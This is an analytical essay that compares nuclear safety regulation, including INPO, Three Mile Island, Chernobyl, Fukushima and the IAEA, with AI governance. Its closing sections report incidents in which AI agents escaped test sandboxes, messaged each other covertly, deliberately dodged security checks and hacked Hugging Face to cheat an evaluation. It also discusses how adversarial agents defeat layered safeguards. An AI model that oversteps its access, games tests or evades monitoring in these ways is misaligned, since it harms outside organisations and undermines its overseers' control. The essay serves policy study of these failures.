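In December 1979, nine months after the accident, the companies that ran American reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They did this about as quickly as the hotline was set up after the Cuban missile crisis, and much faster than any nuclear weapons treaty was agreed. The companies acted out of self-interest, because another meltdown anywhere might turn the public against all of them. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the first detailed study of INPO, takes its title from a speech by Walter McCarthy, the head of Detroit Edison, who told his fellow chief executives that each company with a reactor was a hostage of every other.

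The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill studied INPO in 2010 as a possible model for oil drilling. An inspection team then had about 20 members. A third were permanent staff, a third were on loan from the industry for up to two years, and the rest came from other companies for that one inspection. Teams visited each site every two years for two weeks, watching how people worked and how crews handled simulated emergencies. INPO also posted lessons from each plant on a private website for its other members, without naming the plant.

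INPO graded every site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year its president gathered the chief executives in a private room and showed them all the grades. About 40% of sites received a 1, and 10 to 15% received a 3 or 4. A chief executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain the grade to the others at the meeting. A 5 meant that the plant should shut down, and INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) quotes a passage from Rees in which one executive called the method "management by embarrassment".

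Good grades also lower a plant's insurance premiums. The companies jointly own the insurer, which covers damage to their plants and would probably stop insuring a company that left INPO.

At first INPO sent its inspection reports to the whole industry. Rees read dozens of them and noticed that the inspectors were softening their criticism, because chief executives worried about how a blunt report might affect them. INPO then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and INPO's chief executive later said this made discussions more candid. The public therefore cannot check INPO's judgements, although INPO tells the NRC about serious problems.

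INPO took several years to establish its authority. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research centre, some members challenged it during its first five years, and senior executives responded by strengthening it. The turning point came at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. From December 1984 INPO's inspectors reported serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job, and the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little about them. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. An industry panel convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Other companies took INPO's advice more seriously after that.

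### Did the plants become safer?

American reactors became more reliable. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that they ran about 60% of the time a year after Three Mile Island, and more than 90% of the time in the three years to 2010. Taylor and Wolak cite a 1996 analysis which found that the risk of an unplanned shutdown fell significantly after the accident, especially at the plants where it had been highest. INPO's own index of safety and performance almost doubled between 1995 and 2004. Davies (2026), in *NRC Annual Assessment Places 5 of 95 US Reactors in Second Performance*, reports that the NRC put all but five reactors in the top of its five performance categories for 2025, and the remaining five in the second.

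INPO doesn't deserve all the credit. The NRC tightened its rules at the same time, and Taylor and Wolak point out that larger and more experienced companies took over many plants, reducing the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to 25 by 2012. State regulators and new electricity markets also began to reward owners for keeping their reactors running. These rewards can also work against safety. During a shortage, electricity that costs about $15 per megawatt-hour to produce might sell for $3,000, which could tempt an owner to delay a shutdown needed for safety.

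Meltdowns are too rare to show how much reactor safety has changed. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the rule of three, this shows with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about one in 1,500 per reactor each year. At that limit, the 94 licensed reactors (Congressional Research Service, 2026) would still have a meltdown about every 16 years on average. The record of smaller failures is more informative, and some of those failures were serious.

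In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin steel lining was still holding in the coolant. The NRC had drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but had let the plant run until February. Congress's audit office later urged the NRC to deal more aggressively with the issues the incident raised. No reactor lid had corroded like this before, so inspectors who looked only for repeats of known failures would probably have missed it.

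Critics also say that regulators grew too close to the industry. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by the watchdog group POGO, takes its title from an NRC official's complaint in 1987 that the agency had essentially left the industry to regulate itself. The Union of Concerned Scientists reviewed 14 special inspections that the NRC made in 2010 after troubling events, and concluded that many of the events happened because owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated problems they already knew about. But the inspections also show that the NRC was finding trouble before it turned into a meltdown.

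### Chernobyl and the limits of voluntary review

INPO could do little about reactors abroad. On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test at low power with most of the control rods pulled out. Inserting control rods normally slows a reactor, but these rods had graphite tips that briefly sped up the reaction. Soon after the operators pressed the emergency shutdown button, which inserted the rods, the reactor exploded. It had no containment building like the one at Three Mile Island. About 30 people died within months, and Soviet authorities evacuated more than 100,000. The World Health Organization later estimated that up to 4,000 of the people most exposed would eventually die from the radiation. Other estimates are much higher.

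Soviet specialists had seen the effect of the graphite tips at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected the design, and the operators at Chernobyl did not understand the danger. After the accident, engineers modified the other reactors of this type.

In May 1989 operators from around the world met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which extended peer inspections and shared event reports to other countries. Governments followed with the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which took effect in 1996. Its members report on their own plants, normally every three years, and answer questions from the others, but there is no penalty for a poor report. In the latest round, according to the summary report of the Convention on Nuclear Safety (2026), 13 countries sent no report and 11 sent theirs late. None of the 13 has a nuclear power plant, but China, which has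 one of the world's largest fleets of reactors, was among those that reported late.

Tokyo Electric Power (TEPCO), which owned the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, belonged to WANO, and Japan had joined the convention, but neither membership led TEPCO to build a higher sea wall. TEPCO had prepared the plant for a tsunami of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated, from a government body's assessment of earthquake risk, that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the estimate and asked an engineering society to study the method. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the plant's backup generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. More than 2,000 people later died from the strain of evacuation and its aftermath, far more than the radiation is known to have killed.

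Further south, the owner of the Tokai plant had raised the wall around its seawater pumps in response to a new local tsunami estimate. The wave there was higher than the old wall but lower than the new one, and the plant kept enough power to cool its reactor.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the hazards behind Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima beforehand and failed to act for social, political and economic reasons. If so, these accidents don't quite fit Perrow's theory, which treats such accidents as unforeseeable. But investigators look for ignored warnings after a disaster and seldom count the warnings that no disaster followed. TEPCO's managers had an uncertain estimate rather than a forecast, and Japanese judges disagreed about how much weight the managers should have given it. A Tokyo court held former executives liable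 in 2022, and a higher court reversed the decision in 2025. Watertight doors and a few generators on higher ground would have been a fairly cheap way to act on the estimate while the study continued.

### How much did safety cost?

The oil spill commission writes that the reaction to Three Mile Island kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for more than three decades. The accident and the rules that followed did make building harder. Owners had to redesign half-built plants, and many reactors finished in the 1980s took ten years or more to build. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion and never entered commercial service, largely because the NRC now required an emergency plan for the surrounding area and local officials refused to take part in one.

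However, the decline began before the accident. American companies ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978. Demand for electricity had been growing by about 7% a year, fast enough to double in ten years, but its growth slowed sharply after the oil crisis of 1973. The National Academies' *Nuclear Power* (1992) cites a forecast that peak demand would grow by about 2% a year in the 1990s, fast enough to double only every 35 years. Utilities needed far fewer new plants of any kind, and high interest rates made expensive ones particularly unattractive.

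Safety rules were only one reason costs rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that indirect expenses, such as supervising workers, made up more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Some of this probably still came from safety rules, since crews have to wait while engineers change a design to meet them. France kept building through the 1980s with a few standard designs, while American companies had ordered many different ones. Taylor and Wolak cite research showing that this variety also made American plants less efficient to run.

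Stricter rules therefore probably made the slowdown deeper and longer, but they did not start it. One result was more air pollution from coal plants, which kills people even without an accident. However, a hundred reactors running 90% of the time produce as much electricity as 150 running 60% of the time. If the reforms deserve even part of the credit for that improvement in running time, they offset some of the harm they did.

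### What made learning possible

The harm from reactor accidents was bounded. Three Mile Island ruined one reactor and killed nobody, so the industry could study the accident and change. Even after the Chernobyl disaster, other countries and operators could act on its lessons.

The small number of operators also helped. In 2010 the chief executives of all 26 American nuclear companies could sit in one room. Their companies ran a small number of reactor designs at fixed sites, so a fault at one plant was usually relevant to others. The oil spill commission doubted that the same arrangement would work as well for offshore drilling, where companies are more varied, use changing technology and don't want rivals to see it.

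The nuclear companies shared an interest in preventing an accident at any reactor, because electricity can come from other sources and one meltdown might close them all. Taylor and Wolak contrast this with banking. A government cannot respond to one reckless bank by closing every bank, so banks have less reason to police each other.

Finally, the NRC could close a plant, which INPO had no legal power to do. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) tried supervision without such backing in 2004, when it let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, after Bear Stearns collapsed, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

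## How far does the comparison between AI and nuclear technology hold?

A lesson from nuclear technology carries over to AI if AI shares the particular feature that the lesson depends on. For example, AI developers can learn from failures as American reactor operators did if AI shares the features that made this learning possible. A long list of similarities and differences settles little by itself.

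### What researchers use the comparison for

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the web for English-language work that combined AI with terms such as "arms control" and "IAEA", then checked reference lists for more. She kept works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She excluded works that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations about AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

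This selection favours people who found something useful in the comparison, because a critic who rejected it and recommended nothing would have been left out. The review is therefore better evidence of how researchers use the comparison than of whether they should use it.

The works deal with four problem areas:

- the early years of a transformative technology, including the period when scientists could foresee the bomb but nobody had built one;
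- international security, including arms races and deterrence;
- international institutions and agreements;
- safety regulation within a country, often with the NRC as a model.

Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can help even where the technologies are quite different. For example, it can supply concepts. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues adapted mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which no power rushes to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its computing facilities. Kluth's *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* borrows the game of Chicken from Cold War strategists. In this game, two drivers race towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve, and they may crash although neither wants to.

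Researchers also look to nuclear history for warnings. Toby Ord found that Soviet spies infiltrated the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy. He therefore rejects plans to postpone AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives, because close rivals would leave little time for it. Nuclear history also widens the range of options people will discuss. Serious officials once proposed international ownership of uranium mines, which makes it harder to dismiss a similar plan for AI as absurd.

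This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the comparison very hard to fault, since similarities and differences both yield lessons. Concepts borrowed from nuclear strategy also bring assumptions. Deterrence by sabotage, for example, works only if governments can tell how close a rival is to superintelligence, which is much harder to detect by satellite than a missile silo.

### Intermediate levels and civil products

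A country either has a nuclear bomb or it doesn't. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that even an old and crude bomb transforms a country's position in the world, whereas an AI model's value varies with how well it performs. Of all the differences between the two technologies, this one most favours gradual deployment, because AI developers can release a model, see what goes wrong and then train a better one. The Manhattan Project had no equivalent. Horowitz and Kahn allow that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting lead all at once, which is the case that worries people who want a halt, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

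According to *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), one difference between AI and nuclear weapons is that AI's advantages do not level off. Once each superpower could destroy the other, another thousand warheads should have added little, although both kept building. With AI, each advance can be expected to bring a further advantage, so no government or company reaches a point where it clearly has enough.

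AI also has civil uses at every level, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Customers find faults that laboratory staff would not think to look for. But they also build their businesses on the models, so the entrenchment Collingridge described sets in early and every pause costs the developer money.

Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks in September 2026, contrasts this with what the US military calls surety, which means keeping nuclear weapons safe, secure and under control. AI companies make money by distributing models quickly and widely. They have taken some steps towards more cautious release, such as giving trusted users early access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 so that those users could fix weaknesses in their software, but Gibbons calls such steps modest. She argues that if advanced models are as dangerous as some experts claim, they need the same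 surety as nuclear weapons, and she questions whether that is still possible.

### Who drew the line around peaceful uses?

Klyman and Piliero think nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because its peaceful uses are clearly distinct from its military ones. A country can run power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, and the United States has sought arrangements of this kind with nearly 50 countries. But an AI model that helps chemists find new medicines could also help a terrorist make a nerve toxin, and it has no separate modes for the two uses.

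Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, disagrees with the nuclear half of this contrast in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, pointing out that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were disputes about where the line ran. Governments settled where to draw it through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and adopted the instruments they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable.

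Uranium enrichment supports her point. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to about 3 to 5% and a bomb typically uses about 90%, but the same kind of centrifuge can produce both. The IAEA counts uranium as highly enriched from 20%, a threshold officials chose on a continuous scale. Plutonium doesn't mark a clear line between civilian and military use either, since France has long extracted it to make reactor fuel.

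Some difference remains, because an inspector can measure enrichment with an instrument and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous a model is. People who want to deploy AI gradually must negotiate a limit and also invent a way to measure whether a model exceeds it. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers that finds traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI, proposes an "AI cartel" that would face the same problem. The cartel would distinguish military from civilian applications, so its members would first have to agree on which applications are military and which are civilian.

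### Copies that nobody can recall

Armies can guard nuclear weapons, and other governments tend to notice when reactors, centrifuges or scientists cross a border. Nothing comparable limits the spread of an AI model after its developer publishes the weights, and Klyman and Piliero write that users can cheaply remove its safeguards by training it further. They noted in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were free to download. Publishing the weights therefore leaves the developer no chance to correct a mistake, even if the model is only slightly better than the previous one.

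But copying helps a developer that keeps the weights private and sells access. The developer can replace a faulty model for every customer within hours, whereas the United States took decades to refit its bombs. All copies share the same faults, so a failure at one customer can reveal a problem that affects the others, much as a stuck valve at one reactor could for others of the same design. The shared faults also mean that all copies can fail together. On balance, copying makes gradual deployment easier for a hosted service and close to impossible for published weights.

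### Who decides on a release?

Governments built the first nuclear weapons and still control them. Klyman and Piliero count 51 notable machine-learning models built by companies in 2023 and two built by governments. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) write that the leading AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can design rules.

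Gibbons compares the heads of AI companies with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions, but voters elect presidents, Congress can impeach them, and officers can refuse their unlawful orders, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Unlike those who reject the nuclear comparison, Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, thinks AI should be controlled like nuclear technology now. In *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, he gives as a reason that the head of one leading company has himself compared the most powerful systems to weaponisable nuclear material.

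Private ownership makes gradual deployment harder where it brings competition, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. But private ownership also puts developers under national law. A government can close a company's facilities, as the NRC did at Peach Bottom, whereas nobody could order the Soviet Union to stop building bombs. This gives some support to the argument in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) that governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks.

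Reactors are a better comparison for AI than bombs, but the comparison has a major weakness, which is that AI companies have more to lose by sharing their mistakes. American electricity companies in 1979 mostly served separate regions, so they lost little by telling each other what had gone wrong. AI companies compete for the same customers, and a rival might learn how a model works from an honest account of its failure.

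### Agreement about danger without a Hiroshima

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the controls on nuclear weapons to a global consensus that formed after people saw what the bomb could do. AI has had no such event, and experts still disagree widely about how dangerous it is.

In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported that advanced models had got out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. This caused alarm in Washington. But an essay in Foreign Affairs that September, which Minval published in Russian translation, argues that the incidents are unlikely to create the lasting political pressure that a system of oversight needs, because they were remote from most people's lives and had not led to large-scale damage.

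Röhrlich thinks it is too simple to say that Hiroshima shocked leaders into action. Several people who shaped early nuclear policy believed they could not stop the bomb from spreading, and the first international authority took more than a decade to build. When Eisenhower proposed the IAEA, he also wanted to legitimise nuclear technology despite its risks and to draw public attention away from its military side.

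The record supports her. A near miss can be enough to produce a modest measure like the hotline, which opened within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. But even the destruction of two cities did not quickly produce a far more demanding one, as the Baruch Plan failed while Hiroshima was still fresh in everyone's memory.

Gradual deployment is supposed to produce small failures instead of a disaster like Hiroshima, but small failures convince fewer people that the technology is dangerous. Disagreement about the danger makes this worse, because people will see the same incident as a bug if they expect the next model to be harmless and as a warning if they expect a catastrophe.

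Harm from AI need not come suddenly. *Today's AI Threat*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, likens the AI threat to nuclear winter, the slower climatic effect of a nuclear war, and warns that equating AI with a nuclear attack encourages all-or-nothing thinking. If harm builds up slowly, people may have more time to correct it, but there may never be a single event that everyone recognises as the warning.

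### Software that can act on its own

Unlike a bomb in storage, an AI system can break out of its confinement by itself. In July 2026, some agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) that OpenAI was testing broke out of the test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. Gibbons concludes from this incident that surety is much easier to achieve for nuclear weapons than for advanced AI.

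Her point limits how far nuclear safety engineering can serve as a model for AI, though it is otherwise one of the best available. Sandia's engineers designed barriers against fire, impact and stray electricity, none of which searches for a weak spot. Suppose a safeguard blocks all but one of 10,000 possible routes. An accident that takes a route at random has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through, but an agent that tries a thousand different routes an hour will get through within ten hours.

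A second safeguard of the same kind also adds less protection than it would against accidents. For random accidents, the two failure rates multiply, so the chance that both safeguards fail is one in 100 million. But if the agent can tell when it has passed the first safeguard, it can then work on the second and get through both in at most 20 hours. Developers who borrow nuclear risk targets without allowing for this difference will greatly overestimate how safe their systems are.

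Software failures are easier to study than nuclear accidents. Investigators can read an agent's recorded steps and run the same model in the same situation thousands of times, whereas nobody could repeat the Goldsboro bomber crash to measure how often the last safety switch would hold. Investigators could therefore learn more from AI near misses than from nuclear ones, provided the model does not detect that the rerun is a test.

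### An IAEA for AI

Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the IAEA was a precedent for AI regulation, and he and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed a similar body that year. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, have also cited the IAEA as a model. In the proposals that Hatz reviews, an AI agency would set safety standards, do technical research, check compliance and help countries cooperate on peaceful uses.

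Many of the works she reviews are sceptical. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but software is easy to copy and constantly changes. The IAEA deals with governments, while most AI developers are companies. Speed is another worry, since the IAEA began work more than three and a half years after Eisenhower proposed it. Counted from ChatGPT's release, the same interval ends in July 2026, the month of the attack on Hugging Face.

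The IAEA has also had trouble enforcing its rules, and the Foreign Affairs essay argues that admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their weapons programmes because of the cost. Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies, and Libya did so under long pressure from the United States and Britain. The essay adds that Israeli air strikes destroyed the Iraqi and Syrian programmes, though Iraq continued its programme in secret after the 1981 strike. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan wanted the bomb enough to get it. An AI agency would probably need similar pressure behind it, which inspectors alone could not supply.

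Horowitz and Kahn's more basic objection is that the nuclear system is an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere. They see no such input for AI and would rather model its governance on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization and the US Food and Drug Administration.

This suits most uses of AI, where harm comes from carelessly made products and companies gain from common rules. It is less convincing when a developer or government expects a decisive advantage from breaking the rules. A drug regulator can keep an unsafe medicine off the market because national law gives it that power, but no international standards body has such power over a major state. Horowitz and Kahn can reply that an IAEA for AI would also lack that power.

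Hatz finds that many researchers now combine functions from several institutions instead of looking for a single institution to copy. That seems sensible, since some of the IAEA's functions suit AI better than others. An agency could collect incident reports and publish standards even if it couldn't count every copy of an AI model.

### Chips as the counterpart of uranium

If governments can control any input to AI, it is the advanced chips that developers use to train and run models. They are physical objects, unlike data and algorithms, and few companies can make them. Nvidia dominates their design, Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the best ones, and TSMC depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China together have more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing power.

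Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has proposed an arrangement modelled on the NPT that would allow only countries with adequate domestic regulation to have powerful chips. Another researcher, Mauricio Baker, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could become about as manageable as it is for nuclear agreements if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

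But the comparison with uranium fails in several places. Girish Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, admit that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also point out that trained weights have no real nuclear counterpart. Every new bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium. Training a model takes a huge number of chips, but it only has to be done once, and anyone with a copy of the weights can skip it. Running the model still takes chips, so a shortage would limit how many copies a thief could run.

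Horowitz and Kahn add that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of advanced chips to China, and that export controls give Chinese companies a reason to make their own. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips a developer needs. If the computing power required for a given capability halved every year, a facility one-eighth the size would be enough after three years. Engineers learned to build bombs with less plutonium, but physics limited how far they could reduce it, and nobody knows of a comparable limit for AI.

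Controls on chips are therefore much better at delaying a competitor than at permanently preventing a technology from spreading. Horowitz and Kahn accept that the controls delay competitors and ask what governments would do with the extra time. In the model of warning and response, people most need time once a warning has arrived, so a delay of even two or three years could be valuable if developers used it to fix faults. It would achieve much less if the countries with the chips used it only to extend their lead.

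### Nuclear lessons that still apply

Nuclear lessons that depend on scarce material apply poorly to AI, but those about rivalry and organisations apply better, because companies and governments will hide mistakes and distrust each other whatever they are building. Ferguson (2026) argues in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* that AI needs the kind of strategic doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War. The Baruch Plan shows one way such an attempt can fail. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not accept a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead, and nothing about AI makes such a rejection less likely.

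Rivals may find it easier to limit behaviour than technology. Klyman and Piliero recommend as a model the Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to limit dangerous manoeuvres by their ships and to give notice of some of them. The agreement did not depend on which ships either side had, so it could last as the ships changed. A similar agreement could require notice of dangerous AI incidents or large training runs. But such an agreement relies on rivals noticing violations, and a training run is easier to hide than a ship that comes too close.

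Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* suggests looking at how states controlled, or failed to control, earlier information technologies, because AGI would also be an information technology. That record is not especially encouraging. In 2015 the American and Chinese presidents pledged not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, a pledge that Klyman and Piliero cite as a success. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it.

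Rivals can also share safety technology. Klyman and Piliero report that the United States shared permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, with the Soviet Union, and they want an equivalent for AI. Jeffrey Ding's study of nuclear safety cooperation suggests that sharing works best for simple devices. Sharing more complex ones requires engineers from both sides to work together closely, which exposes secrets and takes a great deal of trust. A method for securing an AI model may well be complex, since explaining the method could require explaining how the model works.

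The lessons of Davis-Besse and NORAD need less adjustment to apply to AI, because they concern whether a warning reaches someone who can act on it. Alejandro Ortega, drawing on incident reporting in nuclear power and aviation, recommends that AI developers decide in advance which events they must report. Developers have less time to get this right than governments had with nuclear technology. A nuclear agreement typically took about five years, and a company that releases a model every four months will release 15 in that time.

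## What have AI failures revealed so far, and what did developers do about them?

The best-known chatbot failures of 2023 and 2025 happened in public, and users spotted them within days. In 2026, the most serious AI failures happened inside companies during training and testing, and some stayed hidden for months.

### Failures that users noticed

On 7 February 2023 Microsoft released a new version of its Bing search engine, which included a chatbot built on an OpenAI model, to a limited group of people. In long conversations the chatbot often called itself Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, and some of its replies were alarming. It threatened a student who had published its instructions and urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each, and the strangest behaviour mostly stopped.

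Sydney was close to an ideal early failure because it did little harm, users published the conversations at once, and Microsoft could change the service for everybody. But in November 2022 someone using a test version had complained on a Microsoft forum that the chatbot was rude, and the company released it less than three months later anyway. Keeping conversations short kept the chatbot out of the situations in which it misbehaved, but left the cause unexplained.

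On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when their ideas were foolish or dangerous. Altman admitted the problem two days later, and OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

OpenAI's explanation fits Wentworth's argument that training on people's ratings favours the faults they overlook. The company had begun training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreement. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and trusted the test and trial results. It later added tests for sycophancy and said it would treat such problems as a reason to block a release.

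OpenAI had taken several careful steps, but the fault still reached hundreds of millions of people. The company could undo the update within days because it ran the model on its own computers and few people had grown attached to the new version. Withdrawing GPT-4o was much harder. When OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 that August, so many users protested that the company restored it for paying customers within days. GPT-4o had been available for only 15 months, which is very little time for the entrenchment Collingridge described to develop.

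### A model that OpenAI withdrew from its own staff

Around May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model built to work by itself for very long periods had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong when employees began to use the model.

Earlier models had usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one kept trying. In one test, researchers told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the benchmark's rules called for a public submission. The model spent an hour looking for a way past its restrictions, found one and made the submission. In another case, it tried to get solutions that other systems had submitted privately, and wrote in its reasoning that it was deliberately avoiding a security check. Playtech's *OpenAI publică noi incidente cu AI care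 a încercat să ocolească regulile* reports a similar case from 27 May. A researcher told an internal model to stop trying to use another team's work, and the model agreed but later tried again. The researcher noticed before the monitoring system raised an alert.

OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, partly because they were designed for shorter tasks. The company paused internal access to the long-running model and made several changes:

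- It wrote new tests based on the failures.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks.
- It built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each action can look harmless by itself. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user.

OpenAI then replayed a few of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged that the ones they missed were all low-severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the following weeks. The company concluded that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment".

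This is one of the better recent examples in favour of that method. Few people were using the model, someone noticed the problem, and OpenAI paused, fixed it and tested the fixes before continuing. But in one of the "low severity" actions, the model tried to shut down every program it had permission to stop on a machine. The command timed out before doing any damage, which was luck rather than the result of a safeguard.

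OpenAI also couldn't take back the public submission. It quickly closed the entry, but other participants had already seen the idea, and several later record-breaking entries used it, including one by a model from Anthropic. The idea was a harmless way to train small language models faster, but a dangerous idea could have spread in the same way.

In *openai shares some alignment problems*, Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for the pause and for describing it in detail. He objected that better monitoring and memory make misbehaviour rarer but do not fix the underlying fault, that the model will break its instructions to finish a task. OpenAI did try to change the model itself, but most of its fixes were safeguards around it.

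### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published its account of the long-running model on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators connected OpenAI's own agents to an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company was measuring how well several models could exploit software weaknesses. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release caused most of the damage. Its agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online.

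The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. They searched for answers elsewhere and broke into Hugging Face to get them. Some wrote in their reasoning that this was probably unauthorised, then carried on. Many already had the answer they needed, so the attack did not improve their scores, but they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program would also check how they had found the answer.

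Infobae's *OpenAI admitió haber perdido el control de sus agentes de IA autónomos* (2026) gives figures from California's later lawsuit against OpenAI. According to the state, about 1,200 agents took part in the message exchange, and about 700 of them carried out 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 16 July. Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks repairing the damage.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier:

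- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was.
- **27 June.** According to California, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents searching for weaknesses. The company took this for part of the evaluation and continued.
- **4 July.** The agents' activity caused an internal service to fail. OpenAI's security team repaired it and removed the messages without realising what they were for. The service was running again on 8 July, and the agents were back online the same day.
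- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. It did not yet know whose agent it was.

A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, almost eight weeks after the first signs. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, someone had seen the problem early, but the information did not reach the people in charge of the response.

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the attack. By then Hugging Face, the victim, had contained much of the failure by detecting and stopping the intrusion on its own systems. OpenAI locked away the research model, delayed some training, isolated its test environments more strictly and used more computing power for monitoring. It also let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate how the agents had behaved.

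OpenAI looked for causes as well as fixes. It found that this kind of cheating had increased during the research model's training, and that training had then reinforced it. Yudkowsky and Soares had complained in 2025 that developers just retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare. OpenAI's investigation was much closer to the approach they admire in aviation, although it gave a better explanation of how the behaviour became more common than of how to prevent it.

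The company called the attack a "warning shot". That description seems right, because very little protection was left when the attack ended. The agents had administrator access to parts of both companies' systems. The damage stayed limited mainly because Hugging Face detected the intrusion and because the agents were only trying to get the answers to a test. Agents with a more harmful goal could have done far more damage with the same access. By the standard used earlier for nuclear near misses, this was closer to Goldsboro, where one switch held, than to the false alarms of June 1980, when several checks remained.

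### Breaches at other developers and in government tests

Other developers besides OpenAI have lost control of their agents. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured security tests dating back to April. In one case, malicious software from its model Mythos 5 ran on 15 outside systems. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that Meta also found its AI systems had hacked into places they were not supposed to enter. One company's carelessness is a less convincing explanation when several companies independently have the same failure.

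Incident reports seldom include how often things go right, but repeated tests can measure this. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. About 8% of runs therefore contained at least one such action, and those runs averaged almost two each. With so few runs, the true rate could be from about 4% to 15%, even if the runs were independent. The rate in ordinary use might also be very different from the rate under these test conditions.

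A case in Australia took much longer to come to light. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days later.

| Case | Date | When the developer noticed | Disclosure | Harm | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's "Sydney" | February 2023 | Within days | Users published it at once | Threats and disturbing messages | Shorter conversations |
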